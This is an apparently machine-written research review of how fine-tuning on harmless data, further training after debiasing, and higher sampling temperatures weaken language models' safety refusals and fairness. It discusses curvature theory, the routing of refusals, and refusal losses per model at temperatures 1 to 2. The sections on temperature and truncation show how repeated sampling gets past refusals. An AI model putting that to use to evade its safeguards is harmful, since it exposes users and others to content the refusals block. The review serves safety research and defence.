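As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its movement along the harmful direction, p(t), rose from 0 to about 6, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues think a model can tolerate some movement but fails once it leaves a safe region. They found the same steady movement in three models on both Dolly and Alpaca, although Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly on Alpaca, without the late collapse.

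The harmful direction may not be specific to harm. Pushing the weights along it did make models less safe, but Wang and colleagues built it by training a model to copy answers to harmful questions, and they also trained on Dolly and Alpaca by having models copy answers. Any training of this kind may move a model in some of the same directions, whatever the answers contain. They built the safety direction by preference training, so the difference in method could partly explain why the models did not move along it. A direction built by training a model to copy refusals to the same harmful questions would be a useful control.

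### Similarity to the original safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines the original safety data as a possible cause. The researchers trained the base Llama-2-7B model on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose safety examples that were similar to the later fine-tuning data, dissimilar to it, or random, measuring similarity with a model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, models trained on the similar safety examples were up to 10.33% more harmful than those trained on the dissimilar ones. The proposed explanation is that safety training on a narrow range of text produces safe behavior that further training on similar text can easily overwrite.

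That difference is small compared with the collapses in safety in Guo and colleagues' experiments, so similarity probably affects how much safety a model loses more than whether it loses any. How narrow the new data is may also matter. In the same study, training on 100 harmless examples that closely resembled one another raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness from zero to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for a set chosen for its resemblance to harmful data. A company's own data is often repetitive in this way.

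### How curvature could steer training into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may at first miss the directions that refusal depends on, but they argue that the path of training can then bend towards them.

They measure a skill such as refusal by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers:

u(θ) = E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here θ is all the model's weights, x is a request, y is an ideal answer, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in reply to x. The safety lost in fine-tuning a starting model θ* is Δu = u(θ*) − u(θ). On the assumption that the starting model is optimal, meaning that it gives every answer exactly its ideal probability, Δu is the average KL divergence between the starting model's answers and the fine-tuned model's.

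KL divergence is never negative, and here it is zero at the start, so the starting model sits at the bottom of a valley. The slope there is zero, and the loss from a small move Δθ depends on how sharply the ground curves upward:

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

This is a quadratic form: doubling a move in any given direction quadruples the loss. F is the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[∇log π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)ᵀ]

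The vector ∇log π(y | x) gives the sensitivity of an answer's log-probability to a small change in each weight. Each entry of F is the product of two of these sensitivities, averaged over requests and the model's own answers. F therefore measures how strongly a small change to the weights, in any direction, would change the model's output probabilities.

The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. Moving a distance s along an eigenvector causes a loss of ½λs². If s is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 when λ is 100, but only 0.00005 when λ is 0.01. Springer and colleagues assume that a few directions have large eigenvalues and the rest have almost none, so fine-tuning does little harm as long as it avoids those few.

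They also assume that it avoids them at first. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and suppose that it has almost no component along the sensitive directions. They treat training as a smooth path on which the weights always move against the gradient, so the velocity is −g. But g changes as the weights change. By the chain rule, the acceleration is (∇g)g, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and describes its curvature. After a short time t, the model has moved by

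θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½t² (∇g)g + terms in t³

The velocity term is assumed to have almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the acceleration term may point into them, so fine-tuning that starts out avoiding these directions can still curve toward them. Springer and colleagues call acceleration into the sensitive directions curvature coupling, and write γ for its minimum size, weighted by the square root of F.

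The weighted movement into those directions is then at least ½γt², minus an allowance for any slight overlap at the start and another for the terms in t³. Where these are small enough to ignore, the quadratic formula gives

Δu ≥ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

This lower bound grows with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the time multiplies it by 16, so a bound of 0.01 after 50 equal steps becomes 0.16 after 100. If the gradient had overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, the movement would have grown in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time would have only quadrupled the loss. The fourth power could therefore explain why safety sometimes seems to hold and then fail abruptly. The actual loss may exceed this lower bound and need not grow sixteenfold when the time doubles.

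### What the fourth-power result depends on

The most important assumption is that the starting model is optimal, which means no update can make it safer. Real models start out answering some harmful requests, and in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-4B gave fewer harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that for small updates the loss is at least the quadratic formula minus a cubic term. The model's answers then don't have to be ideal, but the assumption still implies that no small update improves safety, so the starting model must be at least a local optimum.

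The proof also has a gap. Its quadratic formula omits terms that can be as large as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1). The fourth-power bound therefore holds only if the omitted terms are negligible, which the proof does not establish. However, t also cannot be too small, because the bending must outweigh the initial overlap. If the overlap has size ε and F's largest eigenvalue is λ_max, this happens only once t exceeds 2ε√λ_max/γ. Early training must therefore mean a period late enough for the bending to dominate and early enough for the approximation to hold, and some models may have no such period.

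Real training also moves in separate steps, each based on a small random batch of data, rather than along a smooth path. Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ, which would have required too much computation, so their experiments don't test the fourth power itself.

They did find that a few directions dominate F. They also scored how far fine-tuning on seven datasets had moved two small models along F's sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the scores mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the ordinary ones. But two of the damaging datasets contained bad medical or risky financial advice, so this result is weak evidence about harmless data. When they used LoRA, the scores did not clearly track the damage.

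Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under conditions that do not always hold. For example, their Llama model scored 1.11 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 before LoRA training on dialogue summaries or school mathematics, and 1.10 afterward.

### The routing account

Guo and colleagues think that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the step that turns this recognition into a refusal. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the model's internal state, a long list of numbers. The state after the last layer determines the scores for the next token. On this routing account, models learn to represent harmful content in pretraining, and safety training makes the late layers turn that representation into a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs those layers, so the model answers a request that it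 still represents as harmful.

The researchers looked for a surviving refusal signal using the logit lens, which converts the state after an intermediate layer into token scores as if it were the last layer. At each layer, they took the highest score among tokens typical of refusal and subtracted the highest score among tokens typical of compliance. In the safety-trained Llama, this margin became positive near the last layer. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, and the margin never became positive.

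They then copied internal states between the two models. Copying the safety-trained model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model at the point where it generates its first token restored 96.9% of the original margin. Copying in the other direction made the margin negative.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only a simple conversion into token scores follows the final layer, so copying that layer's state copies nearly everything that determines the first token. The smaller effect of copying states from earlier layers is more informative. It still does not prove that the damage is in the late layers, because those layers also draw on the states of the words in the prompt, which still came from the other model.

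The speed of recovery is better evidence for this account. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed only one example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks, and trained on it for ten epochs. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries had raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's rate of unsafe answers to 30.9%, and training on this one refusal reduced it to zero without lowering the model's summary score. One refusal can hardly have taught the model what counts as harmful across the test's 11 categories, so most of that knowledge must have survived fine-tuning. Results like these still need a test of whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

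Independent work also suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a different direction for each in models' internal states. Pushing the state along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether models judged the instructions harmful. The paper also found that training models to accept harmful instructions, a harsher test than training on Alpaca, had little effect on their internal representation of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between harmfulness and refusal.

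Fine-tuning may also damage the refusal mechanism itself, not just disturb the output, at least when the training data is harmful. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests then activated the model's original refusal directions less strongly, and the directions themselves had moved. Other training can move them too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a refusal direction taken from a base model works poorly in its later versions. These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues', because a model could keep its representation of harm while its refusal direction moves.

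### Where the explanations conflict

The first-tokens and routing accounts fit together well, because a fault in the late layers would show in the choice of first token. Springer's and Guo's accounts conflict over curvature. Springer and colleagues describe a safety-trained model as sitting in a sharply curved valley, but Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues for safety by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then raised the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the science questions.

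This increase in curvature may result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from gradients for a fixed set of refusals. If a model already gives a refusal nearly 100% probability, there is little left to learn from it, so the gradient is small. Once fine-tuning makes that refusal unlikely, the gradient grows, and the apparent curvature grows with it. If the flatness before fine-tuning is real, it would make γ smaller and the predicted loss of refusals slower, but it wouldn't refute Springer's formula.

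Springer and Wang also disagree about the path. In Springer's theory, movement into the sensitive directions starts slowly and accelerates. Wang and colleagues saw the model move rapidly in their harmful direction from the start and then slow down, with safety collapsing during the slowdown. Either account could explain a late collapse, Springer's because the path bends and Wang's because the model leaves a region where it could tolerate the movement. The comparison isn't exact because Wang's harmful direction may not be one of the directions in which F is large.

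The most practically important dispute is whether a team could keep the useful part of an update and discard the part that harms safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tried this on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and extracted the main directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update along those directions. This part improved mathematics more than a random part of the same size, but it also increased harmfulness more. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed those directions from the update, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.

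Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. In the developers' chat models, the updates from training on mathematics and on harmful data overlapped more with each other than either did with the update from the original alignment training. This somewhat supports the suspicion that Wang's harmful direction partly reflects fine-tuning in general. But in models they had tuned specifically for safety, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update, so learning mathematics does not especially resemble learning harmful behavior.

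Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since they restored refusals with almost no loss in task performance. They also report that the safety gradient lies mainly in a few directions, nearly opposite to the harmful gradients. Both groups could be right if a small correction specific to safety exists but can't be found from the main directions of a weight difference. A model's refusals may be most sensitive to directions other than those in which training moved it furthest.

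A similar distinction may reconcile Ponkshe's results with Zhao's. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produce broadly overlapping internal states, but they compared the main directions of variation, and a single smaller direction could still separate the two kinds of prompt.

If refusal and mathematics do turn out to depend on the same sensitive directions, Springer's assumption of almost no initial overlap would be wrong. The puzzle would then have a simpler answer, because a mathematics update would move the model along those directions from the start, without the path having to bend.

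### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this with one safety-trained model and several harmless datasets. They would first find the directions to which the model's refusals are most sensitive, using answers sampled from the model instead of fixed refusals. Then they would fine-tune it on each dataset, saving the weights after every step. If movement along those directions grew in proportion to t from the first step, ordinary overlap would be the better explanation. If it started near zero and grew with t², that would support Springer's explanation. They would need to repeat the test with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, since the two methods have given such different results.

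To test whether movement along the sensitive directions causes the loss of refusals, researchers could repeat the training while blocking that movement, recalculating the directions as the model changed. A control run would block the same number of random directions. If the model kept its refusals and still learned its task, safety and ability would be separable in practice. If protecting refusals always reduced task performance by a similar amount, Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion would seem correct even for the directions in Springer's theory.

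Researchers could test the routing account by swapping weights instead of internal states. They could put the original model's last few layers into the fine-tuned one and see whether refusals return while the new skill remains. They could also freeze those layers throughout fine-tuning. If refusals still weakened just as much, changes to those layers could not be the main cause.

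## How reduced bias returns after further training

Further training can also undo work that made a model less biased. This is harder to notice than a model that stops refusing harmful requests, because a biased answer can look like an ordinary helpful one. If a lending model rejects a woman's application, the rejection may be justified, and any bias shows only when someone compares it with the model's decisions on similar applications from men.

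### How researchers measure bias

Intrinsic tests examine the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences. Extrinsic tests give the model a task, such as sorting people by occupation, and compare how well it treats different groups.

StereoSet is a common intrinsic test. Each of its sentence items has a gap and three possible fillers: one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one unrelated. For example, an item might be "My grandfather is ___ with computers", with "hopeless", "brilliant" and "purple" as the choices. The unrelated word is included to test whether the model gives meaningful words a higher probability than meaningless ones. The bias score is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotypical word a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50 doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, since a model that stereotyped old people and reversed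 every stereotype about women could also average 50.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, describe another weakness. Suppose a test compares "John completed his PhD" with "Mary completed her PhD". A model may prefer "John" only because that name is more common in its training text. Another test, CrowS-Pairs, tries to avoid this by reversing what it scores:

StereoSet: (1/|M|) Σ log P(w | U), summed over each word w in M

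CrowS-Pairs: Σ log P(w | M and the rest of U), summed over each word w in U

M is the set of words that differ between the two sentences (here "John" and "his"), |M| is the number of words in M, and U is the set of words the sentences share. StereoSet measures how probable the name is given the rest of the sentence, while CrowS-Pairs measures how probable the rest of the sentence is given the name.

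BBQ is a multiple-choice test about short scenes. An item in this format might read, "A 78-year-old and a 22-year-old were waiting in a phone shop. Who needed help with their phone?" The choices are the older person, the younger person and "can't be determined". The scene doesn't include the answer, so the last choice is correct, and a model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype. Other versions of an item add a sentence that gives the answer, and the model then has to follow the text even where it contradicts the stereotype. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It doesn't show whether errors tend to match the stereotype, because wrongly picking the younger person lowers accuracy as much as wrongly picking the older one.

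Extrinsic tests are closer to real use. One such test uses BiasBios, a collection of 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The model predicts each person's occupation from their biography, with the sentence that names the job removed. If it correctly classified 80% of the male surgeons and 65% of the female ones, the gap for surgeons would be 15 percentage points. Researchers average these gaps across occupations.

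A good intrinsic score is weak evidence of low extrinsic bias. Kaneko and colleagues compared three intrinsic and three extrinsic measures across 28 versions of seven models. After fine-tuning, only one of the nine pairings had a statistically significant rank correlation, a modest 0.38. A company therefore can't infer from a good StereoSet score that a recruitment tool built on the model will be fair.

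### The dispute over debiasing once

Around 2020, most research on this problem used BERT, a 2018 Google model, and its relatives. BERT fills in missing words instead of writing answers. To use it, a team adds a small classification layer on top and trains the whole model on the team's own labelled examples. If debiasing survived this training, one group could debias a model and everyone else could reuse it.

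Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that the reduction in bias partly survived further training. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to detect hate speech and penalised it for relying on words such as "Muslim". Then they replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on a different hate-speech dataset with no further debiasing. They measured bias on 77,000 sentences built from templates, adding up how far the model's false-positive rate for each group differed from its overall rate.

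| Training before the final task | Unevenness, final task on Gab posts | Unevenness, final task on Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Hate speech, without debiasing | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Hate speech, with debiasing | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| None, but debiasing during the final task | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Lower scores are better, so the debiased model beat one with no earlier training. But a model trained earlier on hate speech without debiasing showed most of the same improvement, and the remaining differences were within the variation between runs. A second test, on 25,000 harmless sentences from *New York Times* articles, gives clearer support. After fine-tuning on Stormfront posts, the debiased model was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the model trained earlier without debiasing and 73.1% for the one with no earlier training.

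The results for gender were worse. Jin and colleagues debiased a model on occupations, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences differed by 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 points for a model fine-tuned on the pronoun task without being debiased first.

Two years later, Kaneko and colleagues reported that debiased models relearn bias. They tested seven BERT-type models and three debiasing methods. One method swapped gendered words in the training text, such as changing "his" to "her" in "the doctor treated his patient". All three methods reduced bias on the intrinsic measures. After fine-tuning, however, the debiased models were generally more biased than the originals when predicting occupations and when judging whether one sentence follows from another. They were less biased only when judging how similar two sentences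 are.

The researchers also saved copies of two models every 500 steps during fine-tuning, up to step 5,500. Extrinsic bias rose in both the debiased and original models, and the benefit of debiasing shrank. Some of this rise would happen in any model, because a classifier that has not yet learnt to recognise surgeons can't be much better at recognising male surgeons than female ones. Comparing debiased and original models at the same step is more informative, and some debiased models were already more biased than the originals early in training.

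Kaneko and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the narrowness of Jin and colleagues' evidence, which they described as one model and two datasets about gender. Jin and colleagues did use only one model, but they used six datasets covering three kinds of bias, including bias against African American English. They also claimed only that the effects of debiasing partly carry over, and found that debiasing on the final task usually worked better.

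A more likely reason is that the two groups debiased their models at different points. Jin's group debiased a model while training it for a task much like its later one, and taught it to ignore words that would also appear in the later data. Kaneko's group debiased general-purpose models on news text, before training them for any particular task. When Jin's group moved a model from one gender-related task to quite a different one, the debiasing didn't carry over well either. So the groups' results conflict less than their papers suggest.

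### How the bias gets back in

The new training data is often biased. Kaneko and colleagues distinguish bias in the text from bias in the labels. A sentence that calls all Muslims terrorists is biased whatever its label. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are both harmless, but labeling the first as implying the second teaches the model that nurses are women. Past loan decisions used as labels can also teach the model bias if loan officers treated similar applicants differently.

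All three fine-tuning datasets mentioned men more than women. The inference data had 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones. Models became more biased after training on the more male-dominated datasets. But dataset size rose in the same order, from 5,700 examples to about 393,000, so longer training could also explain the pattern.

Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, varied the make-up and the amount of fine-tuning data separately. They debiased BERT by swapping gendered words, then fine-tuned it on sets of 10,000 examples in which the share of sentences with feminine words ranged from none to all. They also used sets of 100 to 10,000 examples with no feminine words. Bias changed with the make-up of the data, and smaller sets led to lower StereoSet scores. With little training,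 a debiased model stayed close to its starting score, and its score peaked at around 55 across all the tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that the debiased model's score before fine-tuning is roughly the lowest that a fine-tuned version can reach, as long as the new data contains some bias.

They also found that fine-tuning a BERT model that had not been debiased could lower its StereoSet score. This suggests that fine-tuning moves a model towards a level of bias that depends partly on the new data, so a debiased model becomes more biased and a heavily biased one may become less biased.

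Liu and colleagues attribute the return of bias to forgetting, which may also erode refusals. They measured how much each attention head, a component that relates words to each other, contributed to gendered predictions. The pattern changed during debiasing and again during fine-tuning, even among models that started from the same debiased copy. When they limited changes to the heads that debiasing had corrected, the fine-tuned model's bias score moved closer to the debiased model's.

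An earlier experiment by Jin and colleagues shows that forgetting can't fully explain why bias returns. They froze all the debiased weights and trained only the new classification layer, so the model had nothing to forget. With Gab posts as the final task, this reduced unevenness from 12.2 to 7.8. With Stormfront posts, it made bias worse, and accuracy on the harmless news sentences fell from 81.2% to 64.6%. A new layer can evidently learn a biased rule from unchanged representations. The frozen models were also worse at detecting hate speech, which may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

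### Fixes that cover only some wordings

Many debiasing methods work from a list of words. They swap "he" and "she", or penalise a model for relying on the names of certain groups. Further training can then bring the bias back through words that aren't on the list.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tested this with BERT and the biographies. They used a version of the data without pronouns, but words such as "mother" still revealed a person's sex. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation made no difference. They then found common words in the biographies that BERT represented similarly to "he" or "she". Deleting the top 75 reduced the bias in every occupation.

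They also estimated how much of the final bias came from the original model and how much from the fine-tuning data:

log(bias in decisions) = β₀ + β₁ × (bias in the original model) + β₂ × (share of women in the occupation's training data)

The bias in decisions is the rate at which the classifier recognises women in an occupation, divided by the rate for men. The estimate of β₂ was larger than that of β₁, so the data appeared to matter more. Adding random noise to BERT's word representations before fine-tuning also had little effect on the final bias. But noise is a poor substitute for debiasing, so this doesn't prove that debiasing the original model would be useless.

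Baksi and colleagues' second task is evidence against their paper's title. They fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, and removed mentions of certain groups from the data. This reduced bias only in a model without pretraining, and only when they removed every mention. The pretrained model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Baksi and colleagues think it had learnt this association from the web, where people often use the word as an insult, and could keep it even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

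### From BERT to current models

BERT's standard version has about 110 million weights, while the small chat models in recent experiments have several billion. How people adapt the models may matter more than this difference in size. People fine-tuning BERT add a new classification layer and often train all the weights on hundreds of thousands of examples. A team adapting a chat model today might use LoRA and a few thousand examples. Liu's results suggest that such a short training run would bring back less bias.

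However, further training may reduce fairness more in a chat model than in BERT. Part of a chat model's fairness can consist of behaviour learnt in safety training, such as declining to rank job applicants by religion. Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples could destroy refusals, and such behaviour may be just as fragile. The older studies can't settle the question because BERT had no safety training.

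The findings about data probably carry over to models that generate text. A model that learns to imitate past decisions that favoured men will tend to favour men too, whether it outputs a label or a paragraph. A larger model may also be better at inferring someone's sex or ethnicity from indirect clues, which would make deleting pronouns even less effective.

### Recent tests on code and medicine

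*SAFE-DRIFT* (November 2026) used versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. In one experiment, the researchers trained the plain pretrained model on 15% of a pool of 20,000 programming exercises and measured its StereoSet score before and after. In another, they trained the chat version on 25% of a pool of 2,000 medical exam questions and measured its accuracy on BBQ. They compared five ways of choosing the training examples, including their own, which is designed to limit unwanted changes. The table gives the average change over three runs, with the standard deviation.

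| How they chose the examples | StereoSet score after code (a rise is worse) | BBQ accuracy after medicine, in points (a fall is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.54 ± 0.52 | −2.6 ± 3.6 |
| By similar word patterns (DSIR) | +1.16 ± 0.46 | −0.4 ± 1.1 |
| By expected benefit to the task (LESS) | +1.00 ± 0.71 | +1.4 ± 4.2 |
| For variety (Prismatic Synthesis) | +1.01 ± 0.75 | −7.1 ± 0.0 |
| By limiting unwanted change (SAFE-DRIFT) | +0.15 ± 0.66 | +0.7 ± 3.3 |

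Training on code raised the share of Python problems the model solved at the first attempt by 12 to 14 percentage points. Its average StereoSet score also rose slightly with every selection method, from 64.9 before any fine-tuning to about 66 at most. A score of 64.9 means the model already preferred the stereotype in nearly two-thirds of the items. Nobody had debiased the model beforehand, so the experiment shows that harmless training can make a model a little more biased, but not that it can undo a fix.

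The BBQ results are less consistent. The test had 253 questions, and the researchers set aside half of the reference data for evaluation, so each result probably rests on about 126 questions. If so, a fall of 7.1 points is nine questions. When they repeated the medical experiment to try other reference tests, choosing for variety lowered the score by 4.2 points instead of 7.1, and choosing by word patterns lowered it by 5.4 instead of 0.4. Bias may well have increased in some of these models, but the figures are too unstable to rank the selection methods.

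The format of the medical questions could also have affected the BBQ scores. Exam questions normally have a definite answer, but in BBQ the correct answer is often "can't be determined". A model that has just been trained on exam questions may be more inclined to pick a person instead. This would lower its BBQ score even if it had learnt nothing new about old people or women, although its guesses could still follow stereotypes it had already learnt. Reporting scores separately for BBQ questions with and without a definite answer would help to test this.

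Fine-tuning can improve abilities it wasn't meant to change. When the researchers trained the chat model on conversations about people's feelings, its score on school mathematics rose by 6 to 8 points and its general-knowledge score by 3 to 4. They did not measure bias in that experiment, so these gains are not evidence that such training makes a model fairer.

They suggest that the outcome depends on how much the new task and the monitored behaviour rely on the same directions in weight space. They estimate that 77% of the medical examples would improve task performance partly by moving the model in directions that also affected the monitored behaviour, compared with 31% of the code examples and 8% of the emotional conversations. These figures fit the order of the results, but three experiments with different tests are weak evidence for a general rule.

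### The credit-risk assistant

The clearest recent case of growing bias is the credit-risk assistant that Seth and colleagues trained on loan decisions. After training, the share of its fair-lending answers that cited a protected attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, although it refused general harmful requests only slightly less often. All the general refusal rates they report for this model are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of 200 requests. If so, its refusals fell from 183 to 175.

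The percentages suggest that there were 24 fair-lending prompts. If so, the original model cited a protected attribute in 16 answers and refused twice, leaving six prompts that it probably answered without relying on such an attribute. After fine-tuning, only one such answer was left. But the original model already did so poorly that a team testing it on fair lending would have had reason to reject it before fine-tuning.

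According to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a gap as large as the one between 16 and 23 biased answers would appear about 2% of the time if fine-tuning had made no difference to bias. But a different set of 24 prompts might have given quite different percentages, so the case is better evidence that bias increased than of how much it increased. Repairs raised the general refusal rate above its original level, but the best version still cited protected attributes in 83.3% of its answers.

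It isn't clear what caused the bias. The loan decisions may have been biased, or may have included applicants' personal details, which would have taught the assistant to mention them. Fine-tuning may also have undone earlier training against discrimination. Or the assistant may have become more likely to give a confident reason for every decision, using whatever details the prompt supplied. Fine-tuning the same model on the same decisions with all protected attributes removed would help distinguish these explanations. If the assistant cited sex and religion just as often, the personal details in the data could not be the main cause.

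### Hiring, lending and medical decisions

None of these experiments directly measures whether fine-tuning makes a model's real decisions less fair. The lending case counts the reasons an assistant gives under pressure but doesn't measure how often it approves loans for men and women. The biographies test is the closest to hiring, but the model predicts the job a person already has rather than choosing whom to interview. BBQ measures general social stereotypes, so a medical model could do well on it and still recommend different treatment for two patients with the same symptoms.

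A more direct test would use pairs of loan applications, CVs or patient records that are identical except for the person's sex or ethnicity. The tester would give both versions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and count how often the two versions get different decisions. To test for sex bias, the tester would have to change names, family roles and similar clues as well as pronouns, because these can also reveal a person's sex, as the biographies showed.

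## How temperature and other decoding settings change refusals

Decoding settings also affect whether a model refuses, because sampling sometimes picks a token other than the most probable one. App builders raise the temperature to get more varied stories or several solutions to a problem, and a software update can change the default without their noticing.

### Temperature and truncation

The formula that turns a model's token scores into probabilities is called softmax:

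p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over every token j in the vocabulary

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. The ratio of token a's probability to token b's is exp((z_a − z_b)/T), so raising T has the same effect as shrinking every gap between scores. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token's probability approaches 1, which is why a temperature of zero conventionally means greedy decoding.

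Most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense at any one point in a text. Each has a tiny probability, but at high temperatures these add up, and a single nonsensical token can derail an answer. Most software therefore discards unlikely tokens before it samples, which is called truncation. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces. Temperature resizes the pieces, while truncation removes the smallest ones and stretches the rest to fill the gap.

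The truncation method matters most at high temperatures. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on fixing 100 software bugs. At temperature 1, the model fixed 33–37% of them with every method. At 1.5, it fixed 1% with top-p set to 0.9 and 50% with min-p set to 0.1. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so top-p has to include many poor tokens to reach 90%, whereas min-p excludes tokens that are much less likely than the top one. High temperatures used to produce mostly gibberish, which is rarely dangerous. Methods such as min-p make high temperatures practical, so the effect of temperature on refusals matters more than it did.

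### An example with two tokens

Suppose a model responding to a harmful request has only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and the refusal token's score is higher by 4. At temperature 1, the refusal token has a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 0.982. Temperature 2 halves the gap between the scores, which lowers the probability to e²/(e² + 1), or 0.881.

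This drop in refusals matters more because users can ask more than once. Over ten independent samples, the chance of at least one non-refusal is 1 − 0.982¹⁰, or about 17%, at temperature 1 and 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%, at temperature 2.

Truncation can remove this risk or leave it untouched. Suppose the software applies the temperature first and then top-p at 0.9. At temperature 1, the refusal token alone has more than 90% of the probability, so the software discards the other token and the model always refuses. At temperature 2, the refusal token has slightly less than 90%, so both tokens stay and the full 72% risk returns. The change happens at a temperature of about 1.8. Top-k has no effect on this example unless k is 1. A team that tested top-p only at temperature 1 could therefore conclude that its model was safe and miss the risk at temperature 2.

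In real models, many tokens can begin an answer, and most of them don't determine whether it will be a refusal. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first-token probabilities for a case where Qwen3-8B refused a harmless question about killing an opponent in the video game Call of Duty. The most likely tokens were "I" (60.8%), "As" (20.7%), "It" (16.1%), "Kill" (0.9%) and "Sure" (0.4%). An answer that begins with "I" could continue as "I'm sorry" or "I'd suggest", so later tokens matter too. If these five were the only candidates, a temperature of 2 would raise the combined chance of "Kill" and "Sure" from about 1% to 9%, which would be an improvement here because the question was harmless.

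The example also uses the same gap in scores for every request. A real model may refuse one request with near certainty and another only narrowly, and a higher temperature mostly affects the narrow cases. The example has no nonsense tokens either, whereas a real model that fails to refuse at high temperature may produce gibberish instead of help.

### Lost refusals in seven models

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how temperature affects refusals in seven chat models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, the largest with 27 billion weights. They used 2,650 prompts, 1,300 of them harmful. For each model, they recorded which prompts it refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

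On average, sampling kept 96.8% of the greedy refusals at temperature 1, 95.1% at 1.5 and 91.9% at 2. The losses look larger if a refusal counts as lost when at least one of ten samples is a non-refusal. The table gives the share of refused prompts that meet this criterion, leaving out garbled answers.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
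| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the share of prompts that Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse only from 17.2% to 25.1%, so most of the prompts it failed to refuse at temperature 2 would probably have been a risk at temperature 1 as well. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose nearly fivefold.

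The failures also cluster on certain prompts. At temperature 2, about 9% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses were non-refusals, including garbled ones. Ten samples per prompt produced at least one non-refusal for a quarter of the prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, that share would have been more than half.

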